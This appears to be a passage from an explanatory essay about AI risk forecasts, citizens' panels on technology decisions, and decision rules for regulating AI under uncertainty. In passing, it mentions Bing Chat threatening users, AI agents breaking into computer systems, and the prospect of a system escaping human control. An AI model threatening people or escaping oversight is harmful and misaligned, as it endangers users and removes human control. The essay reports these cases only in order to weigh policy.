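| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI questions but better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. A habit of expecting slow change would explain both results, since it would make forecasts more accurate for hydrogen and less accurate for AI. Across all scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than assuming that recent trends would continue.

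Forecasters more recently made the same mistake about AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most but predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

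In the tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including existential ones. The results therefore give no reason to think that the most accurate forecasters favoured one side, or that people who were right about AI's progress are also right about catastrophe. This is weak evidence in either direction, because few questions had resolved and the four AI results probably reflect a single surprise about how fast language models would improve.

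How much the error should worry a sceptic depends on why they were sceptical. If they thought extinction was unlikely because they expected nobody to build advanced AI for a very long time, they should raise their estimate now. Test scores are much weaker evidence for changing it if they mainly thought that killing everyone would be difficult, or that societies would respond to early signs of danger.

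The sceptics in the 2023 project held a mixture of these views. They already expected very capable AI by 2100, so faster progress doesn't contradict that view. But they placed most of the harm after 2100, partly because they thought AI would take centuries to displace humans. If displacement now looks likely to take decades, they should move some of the probability they gave to later centuries into this one.

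### Forecasts and changes of mind in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Readers need to check what such surveys asked. After the institute published *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its first report on the panel, a reader pointed out that it described some answers as probabilities although the question had not asked for any, and the institute changed the wording.

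In spring 2026 the panel still gave distant dates for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters expected an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037.

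In 2022 the superforecasters had been the slower group. They may have learned from their mistakes, but the surveys involved different people and questions, so the comparison can't show whether they did.

Changes of mind are easier to see in individual forecasters than in groups, because a group's median can move just because different people answer. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers, described changing his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

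Patel changed his mind in response to a demonstration, as the sceptics of 2023 said they would. But the change was about *when* AI will become extremely capable, which is a different question from whether it will cause a catastrophe. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other fields, because its answers are unusually easy to check.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, postponed their forecast dates for artificial general intelligence during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026. Public revisions like these give others a chance to see which evidence a forecaster responds to, although critics can present them as indecision.

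### Public debates and joint statements

Most people encounter this dispute in a less careful form. At a public Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and fellow researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. The winner is the side that gains votes, so the sceptics won when that share fell by a few percentage points.

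Such a small change is weak evidence of who had the better arguments. The totals show only the net change in votes, so a few people may have changed their minds in one direction or many in both. The motion was also vague enough that a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably vote either way. The sceptic who called 1% a high risk might have voted with Bengio.

Pinker's complaint that debates reward clever put-downs applies much less to an adversarial collaboration. Participants in the 2023 project had no audience, the published report used pseudonyms for them, and they had to summarise their opponents' views. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. However, the project took more than a thousand hours of participants' time and involved 22 people, while a debate can reach thousands in an evening.

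A joint statement takes much less work and can still reach many readers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who all worked on *AI 2027*, published one in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025 with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Both groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a much stronger and more general kind, which would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that AI companies should be more open about what they are doing.

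Nobody had to abandon a position to sign the statement, and the biggest disagreement, over whether the stronger kind of AI will arrive soon, remained. Still, the statement helps readers more than the Munk vote does because it shows where the disagreement lies. Someone who read only the two original essays might have thought that Narayanan and Kapoor would be unconcerned about any AI system, however capable.

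The statement would be easier to test if both sides had attached forecasts to it, as Blake and Yael did. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor could say what share of a company's work AI would have to do unsupervised by 2028 for them to doubt that it was spreading gradually, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues could say below what share they would accept that it was.

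## Citizens' panels and assemblies on disputed technologies

Even if experts on both sides agreed on every forecast, somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot, who study such a question, discuss it and report a judgement. Governments have used mini-publics on nuclear power and climate change, and several organisers have recently held them on AI.

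### How a mini-public works

Most mini-publics follow roughly these steps:

1. Organisers contact a large random sample of people. From those willing to take part, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and sometimes opinion.
2. Members study a briefing with the main facts and each side's arguments.
3. They talk in small groups, usually with a moderator, and decide what to ask.
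4. Experts or campaigners from opposing sides answer their questions.
5. Members vote, fill in a questionnaire or write a report.

In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, participants answer the same questions before and after a discussion and do not have to agree. Members of a citizens' assembly usually write proposals together and vote on them.

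A deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public *would* think if it had a better chance to consider an issue. An ordinary poll records opinions on subjects people may never have thought about, and a campaign tries to move opinion in one direction. Open meetings attract lobbyists and people with very strong feelings, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* points out. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that participants in a deliberative poll still choose from options the organisers fixed in advance.

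There is good evidence that members learn. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* describes a deliberative poll on whether Denmark should join the euro. At least 20% of participants changed their minds more than once. Participants also learned more about arguments they disagreed with, and a survey three months later found that they had retained this knowledge. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), deliberation can also bring polarised groups closer together on complex policy questions, rather than symbolic ones tied to people's identity.

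People sometimes change their answers just because someone asks them twice, so *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compared members of two large online deliberative polls with people who only took the surveys. For each question, the researchers ranked everyone by opinion before and after. The order changed more among the deliberators than among the survey-only group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. A slanted briefing that pushed everyone the same distance would not have changed the order.

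### South Korea's decision on two reactors

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in May 2017 after promising to scrap two reactors under construction, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The project was 28.8% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Moon suspended the work and let a citizens' panel decide. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported that he had promised to follow its decision "no matter what".

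A committee of nine ran the process. Its staff telephoned about 20,000 people and drew 500 from those willing to take part, matching the group to the wider sample by age, sex and opinion about the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. According to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, the members received a 70-page book in which each side had written its own chapter, and half the copies put the opponents' chapter first. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. Members also watched video lectures from both sides.

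The members met for three days in October and held four one-hour discussions in groups of nine or ten. After each discussion, every group put one question to each side. The speakers had two minutes to answer, and their opponents had two to rebut. Many members complained that they had too little time to talk, partly because they spent much of each hour wording their questions.

In the final vote, 275 members wanted to resume construction and 196 wanted to stop it for good. The committee reported this as 59.5% to 40.5%, apparently after weighting the answers. Its chairman said members had become "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume, but the surveys suggest a smaller shift. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among people who had chosen a side, the share for resuming was 57.0% before they received any information,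 59.3% after they had studied the materials and 59.2% after the three-day forum.

The number of undecided members changed far more, falling from about 130 before the forum to 13 afterwards (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019, *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*). Some members may have switched sides, but any switches nearly cancelled out. Deliberation helped undecided members form an opinion but did little to change the balance between the two camps.

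The panel was also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53.2% wanted South Korea to use less of it, while only 9.7% wanted more. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, suggests that members cared most about safety but thought the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. Neither campaign would likely have proposed finishing the reactors and then cutting back.

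Moon accepted the result within days and said South Korea would build no more plants. The decision on the two reactors lasted. Power Magazine's *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026) reports that Shin-Gori 5, now called Saeul 3, achieved its first chain reaction in April 2026. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023) explains that the next president easily reversed the promised phase-out because Moon's party had never put it into law. In January 2026 the government confirmed plans for two more large reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026).

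### France's climate convention

The Korean panel had one main decision to make, whereas France's Citizens' Convention on Climate produced 149 proposals. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met between October 2019 and June 2020 to find fair ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

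He rejected three of them, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and his government weakened others. Members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. A plan to put environmental protection in the constitution failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. In February 2021, members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

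The convention still influenced a major law, which most advisory bodies never do. But Macron's promise was much harder to enforce than Moon's, because anyone could see whether work on the reactors had resumed, while French ministers could adopt part of a proposal and count it as a success.

### Deliberations on AI

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describe two deliberative polls on AI held in the autumn of 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describe two smaller assemblies.

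| Deliberation | Convener | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | 202 nationally and 52 from Colorado | Rules for software that makes decisions about people, based on a Colorado law |
| India and United States, November 2025 | The Stanford lab with Meta, Microsoft and other companies | 503 | How people should use AI agents |
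| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne | 40 | Attitudes to AI and conditions for its use |
| Snohomish County, Washington | The county | 40 | The county government's own use of AI |

None of the four had extinction or loss of control as its main subject. The Stanford lab's American poll covered predictive software and left out generative AI. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that the main concerns in Switzerland were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

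A campaign group, Project Save the World, came closer with a five-week "AI Risk Inquiry". But the first recommendation in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) is about data centres' energy and water use. A sceptic could also reasonably suspect that a group campaigning against global threats would attract people who were already worried.

It is hard to point to a decision that any of these deliberations changed. The Snohomish assembly had the best chance of changing one, since the county had asked for advice about its own work. Its members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. A university centre convened the Swiss assembly, which made 20 proposals, so no government had promised to act on them.

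People can change their opinions about AI when they discuss it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on a December 2024 workshop held by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. At the workshop, 53.1% of participants changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. These figures count changes in either direction, and some of the changes may have been small.

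These deliberations can't show how AI risk sceptics would respond, because none of them focused on the danger that sceptics doubt. The Korean result is a reason for modest expectations, since most of the visible change in opinion came from undecided people. An AI panel could recruit as the Korean committee did, by first asking people for their views, in this case whether they agree with the 2023 statement on extinction. It could then report separately on those who disagreed.

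Sceptics would also need to trust the process. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) found that Korean participants who thought the deliberation was fair changed their opinions more. Fairness may make people more open to persuasion, or people who have been persuaded may think better of the process.

### Who controls the question and the briefing

*Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) argues that the Korean government used the panel for its own purposes. The government asked about two reactors rather than whether the country should use nuclear power at all. It allowed only three months, which suited the timetable for its next electricity plan. It also refused anti-nuclear groups' request to include more young people and residents from areas near nuclear plants. Nearly 4 million people lived within 30 km of the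 site, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), and a national sample gives them no extra weight.

However, the panel recommended the opposite of what Moon had campaigned for, which makes crude rigging unlikely, although some critics suspected that he wanted a respectable way out of an expensive promise. Huang and his colleagues also rely heavily on interviews with members of environmental groups, whose side had lost. They acknowledge that each camp could object to candidates for the organising committee, which was a useful safeguard.

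Small details can still affect the answers. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, noticed that many members called for help for people living near the plants, a subject the briefing had barely mentioned. The reactors' opponents had raised it in a presentation just before the final survey. Kim and Yim, who are nuclear engineers, blame recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last. But members may simply have found it a good point, and the presentation did not win the opponents the main vote.

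Deliberation doesn't always shift opinion in the same direction. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean case with a Japanese deliberative poll in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. This is some evidence against a built-in bias for or against a technology, but it can't rule out a slanted briefing in either country.

The same concern applies to AI companies. The guiding questions for the forum on AI agents were how people should use them and where users see the most value. Someone who thinks companies should not yet release such agents would have trouble saying so in answer to either question.

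A balanced briefing is also harder to write for AI than for a reactor, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way engineers could check the figures in each Korean chapter. Giving sceptics and worried experts equal space might suggest that experts are evenly divided. Giving them space in proportion to their numbers would require an agreed count, and researchers already dispute the surveys that might provide one. The debate also has more than two sides, since some critics of AI companies care mainly about biased software and consider talk of extinction a distraction.

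Opponents could at least review each other's chapters of the briefing. In the 2023 forecasting project, sceptics and worried participants summarised each other's arguments well, so they could probably agree on a fair description of the dispute. Organisers could also ask members about particular policies, such as compulsory testing before a model's release. They could judge those policies without first agreeing on a probability, as long as the briefing accurately showed how far the estimates differ.

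### Whether a few people can speak for everyone

The Korean panel was large enough to serve as a poll. In the panel, 59.5% supported resuming construction, and the reported margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. A panel of 40 is a much weaker guide to public opinion. If 24 members (60%) support a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 points even for a perfectly random sample, so most of the public might reject the proposal after the same discussion. A vote of 36 to 4 would be much stronger evidence that most of the public would support it.

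No panel is perfectly random, because people can refuse to take part. Only about a quarter of the Koreans who answered the first survey agreed to continue, and 69% of the final panel had attended university. Organisers can match a panel to the population on age and region more easily than on confidence or free time. Members of the same small group also influence one another, so their votes are not fully independent.

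Simulating citizens with AI could make larger panels affordable, but the simulations run by Jang's team did not reproduce the real panel's result. The team used Korean survey records to create 498 simulated citizens for each of six language models. Before any discussion, the share in favour of resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. After the simulated debates, all six models had a majority for stopping construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. The simulated citizens ended up with similar opinions even when they couldn't see one another's messages, so most of the change had little to do with discussion. Jang and colleagues think such simulations may still be useful for finding arguments.

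### Whether governments act on the result

Macron's treatment of the climate proposals supports the complaint that governments take only the advice they like. Governments can treat referendums the same way. In 2018, 59.5% of voters in a Taiwanese referendum voted to repeal the 2025 legal deadline for ending nuclear power. The deadline lapsed, but Huang and colleagues report that the government continued with the phase-out.

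Citizens' panels seem to work better when the government clearly promises in advance to accept the outcome. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argues that the process works better if members expect the government to do so. Two cases can't prove this, but people plausibly work harder when they think their answer will affect the decision.

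Ireland has a better record than France. A citizens' assembly there recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Independence would make it harder for either to steer the discussion, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decision. South Korea's President Moon could restart work on two reactors because a state-owned company was building them, but no single government has that kind of control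 over AI development worldwide.

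## How much evidence to require before acting

A citizens' assembly or government that decides how fast AI should develop will probably have to do so before experts agree on how dangerous it is. Their disagreement is less of an obstacle than it seems, because people with very different estimates of a danger can still agree that a particular measure is worth taking.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a loss *L* has probability *p*, and a measure that costs *C* would avert a share *r* of the loss. The expected benefit of the measure is *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

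*p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would avert half the loss. If the loss is $100 billion, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%. If the loss is $2 trillion, it falls to 0.1%. The table compares these thresholds with the final estimates of the median sceptic and the median worried participant in the 2023 forecasting project.

| Loss | Threshold | Sceptic (0.12%) | Worried participant (20%) |
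|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $2 trillion | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |

For the larger loss, they don't need to settle their argument about the probability, because both estimates are above the threshold. But the sceptic only just agrees. At 0.12% the expected benefit is $1.2 billion, and at 20% it is $200 billion. If the measure cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5% and only the worried participant would support it. (Their forecasts were about an existential catastrophe, which would cost far more than $2 trillion, so these sums only show how the rule works.)

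People can also disagree about whether a measure would work. If it averted only 5% of the $2 trillion loss, the threshold for acting would rise to 1%, and the sceptic would reject the measure even though their view of the danger hadn't changed. They can dispute the cost too, because it includes whatever people give up. Most of the harm from Germany's reactor closures came from coal smoke, which would not have appeared in a budget for the closures.

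In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments and is not fixed. If he is right, a forecast of catastrophe means little unless the forecaster explains which safeguards they expect.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) worries instead that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If someone asked you for a probability, you might reasonably answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

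An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of it in favour and 75% against. Or they might have 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and almost complete ignorance about the rest, which is the same ratio of one to three. In the second case, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, so a measure with a 2% threshold passes only if you use Plausibility. Lohn's method can't determine which number a government should use, but it does identify cases where paying for better information may be wiser than either acting or doing nothing.

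### When it pays to wait

If the $100 billion loss in the earlier example has a probability of 3%, acting now has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion. But if a year of research would show for certain whether the loss is coming, the government could wait and pay for the measure only if it is. The chance of that is 3%, so the expected net benefit of waiting is 0.03 × (50 − 1), or $1.47 billion. Waiting is therefore better, as long as the answer arrives in time to act on it.

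If the evidence might arrive too late, whether to wait depends on how worried you already are. At 3%, waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above about 66%. At 20%, acting now is worth $9 billion and waiting is worth at most $9.8 billion, so waiting is worse if the chance of being too late is even just over 8%. A sceptic can therefore be consistent in wanting to wait when a worried expert does not, even if they agree about how soon the evidence will arrive.

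Both calculations assume that research will settle the matter. That is optimistic for AI, since answering the best question in the 2023 project would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides by 2030.

Waiting is also more dangerous when nobody can undo the harm. Extinction is the extreme case, but a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall the copies either. Measures to reduce a risk can also have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. Patients can die because a ban delayed a treatment, and a government may find it hard to abolish an agency it has created. Legislators can keep more options open by passing a rule that expires after a few years unless they renew it.

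### Losses large enough to justify anything

Some people value human survival so highly that almost no cost seems too great. If extinction is a billion times worse than the cost of a measure that would halve the risk, the measure is worth taking whenever the probability of extinction exceeds two in a billion. Nearly any story about doom passes that test, so critics object that the rule no longer guides decisions and lets people justify whatever they already wanted.

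The objection is right about probabilities that small. A pause in AI development might also have a two-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, for example by delaying a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. Following the rule would then mean both pausing and not pausing. The decision should depend on the measure's net effect, but when the probabilities are that small, nobody can estimate whether it would raise or lower the overall risk.

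Philosophers and lawyers have had similar trouble with the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the principle as "better safe than sorry" but calls its exact meaning highly controversial. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict version would forbid every option, since doing nothing has risks too. A more workable version would count a possible huge loss only if there were some evidence for it, such as a mechanism that experts can describe and tests that show parts of it happening. People would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

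The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is far higher than two in a billion. Spread over the rest of the century, it is roughly one in 60,000 a year. That is about a sixth as likely as the rarest natural events that nuclear plants usually have to withstand, but human extinction would be a far greater loss than a reactor accident.

### How often alarms prove false

Cambridge Network notes that critics of the precautionary principle call it a blunt instrument for killing new technologies. If they are right, a low threshold for action will produce many false alarms. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume of case studies covered only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to provide such examples.

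Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of that volume, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a real one only if regulators had taken action and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67–95%), that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases passed:

- the American programme to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
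- American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- extra planting of maize in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did not return

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. In another third, such as the effect of mobile phones on health, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest were ruled out for other reasons. For instance, the scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not count because no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

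Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their evidence can't support this. They searched for accusations of false alarm, and most of the 88 they found came from four works, several of them by critics of regulation. One was by Steven Milloy, who had headed the campaign group that Philip Morris helped to create. Four of the 88 accusations survived a strict test, which shows only how often such accusations hold up. Measuring how often precaution is mistaken would require a fair sample of all precautionary rules, including the ones nobody complained about. The editors also chose the missed warnings because they had been missed, so comparing the two totals is meaningless.

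The definition also leaves out a good deal. The vaccine scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and British parents responded by having fewer children vaccinated. An alarm that greatly exaggerates a real hazard is also partly false. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but the American research programme found no known harm to most forests.

Some of the undecided cases may eventually join the four, but "high confidence" that something is harmless is hard to reach. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. But a law that required equally strong evidence of safety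 from every AI developer would ban almost everything.

A false alarm can also come from a reasonable decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain was similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and the American government set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

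The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have averted half of a similar loss, the threshold was 135 ÷ (0.5 × 3,900), or about 7%. Scientists at the time believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic, so 7% must have seemed low. (This leaves out both the lives a vaccine could save and the harm it could do.)

The officials are easier to criticise for neglecting the option of waiting. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but according to the minutes, the advisory committee never properly discussed this. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks, but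 the committee should have weighed that risk openly.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, he wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

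Public evidence about AI risk is incomplete, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Researchers can also measure a model's answers in a laboratory more easily than its effects on society. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

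Waiting for more evidence may not help if it is missing partly because nobody has to produce it. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

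They propose 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent assessors do the same, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and would protect whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and Britain and the United States had adopted one each.

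Compulsory records would also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies not to record dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court. An engineer who notices a flaw may then keep quiet. TEPCO's staff had a similar fear, that any safety improvement would look like an admission.

The weakest part of their argument is the claim that such rules have little downside. They answer the fear of a slippery slope by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But officials can misread information, and an agency may find reasons to expand to keep its staff employed. One of the 15 measures would also let courts compare a company's safety records with its competitors', which could expose developers to expensive lawsuits.

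Casper and colleagues also compare a 2024 letter opposing the California bill with statements that tobacco and fossil-fuel sceptics made decades earlier. The letter and the statements sound very similar. The similarity is a warning that people can abuse a call for evidence, but an honest person who wanted more evidence would use much the same words. Asking the person what evidence would be enough is more useful than comparing the wording.

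Casper and colleagues aimed much of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper's group found the article's proposals too vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 others published a more detailed version, which listed such ties. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They recommended that governments make companies disclose more about safety, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

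By then the two camps agreed on most of what governments should do first, but they still differed over how to judge a risk. Bommasani's group emphasises marginal risk, the harm AI makes possible beyond what people can already do with older technology such as search engines. This comparison is useful for judging the risk from instructions for making a weapon, but much less useful for loss of control, because no older technology poses a comparable danger.

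### The case against early rules

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, nobody can use the decision rule with any confidence. That is a strong objection to precise figures, but a government that declines to estimate the risk must still choose whether to act. Doing nothing is the right choice only if the danger is small or the available measures are bad.

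Speculative rules can also address the wrong risks. In 2019 the main worry about OpenAI's GPT-2 was machine-written propaganda, and a law from that year would probably have overlooked agents that break into computer systems. Lawfare makes a similar criticism of recent American bills, which define AI as if it were a static and uniform technology.

Large companies can more easily afford to comply with regulation. A $2 million compulsory audit takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The smaller company may give up or sell itself to the larger one. Legislators can exempt small developers, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks them to spare companies that are not working on the most advanced models. But if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, an exemption based on spending will cover some dangerous models. Casper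 and colleagues defend such cut-offs for process rules, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary paperwork.

People on both the left and the right suspect AI companies of writing rules for their own benefit. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah's version is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a plot, and a company that sincerely believes in a danger can still prefer the remedy that hurts its rivals most.

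### Measures that both sides might accept

Disclosure is the easiest measure to agree on, because it gives sceptics facts to rebut exaggerated claims and gives worried people earlier warning. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Much depends on enforcement, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies its law will affect the rest of the United States and other countries. Someone other than the company has to check what it discloses, because a company will naturally present its own safety work well.

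Incident reports could gradually give AI the kind of record that nuclear power already has, but only if the law is clear about what counts as an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI did not tell European regulators about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about which events companies must report. Sceptics should also want such events recorded, because the record could show that they are rare.

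Outside testing can reassure people as well as alarm them. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Amodei says the search for evidence must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". This requires testers willing to publish a reassuring result. Tests also have risks. AISI's July 2026 incident happened during a safety test, so any law that requires more testing should also require that the tests be properly isolated from the internet.

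Measures that make society more resilient have the broadest appeal, because they help even if AI adds nothing to the danger. According to The Decoder, those in Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework include screening orders for synthetic genes, detecting outbreaks early and securing old software. Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others. Suppose such a programme costs $1 billion and saves $950 million by preventing ordinary crime and disease. Its net cost is then $50 million, and if it would avert half of a $100 billion loss from AI, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.1%, which even the median sceptic would accept. Resilience probably helps less against a system that has escaped human control, though secure software would limit where it could spread.

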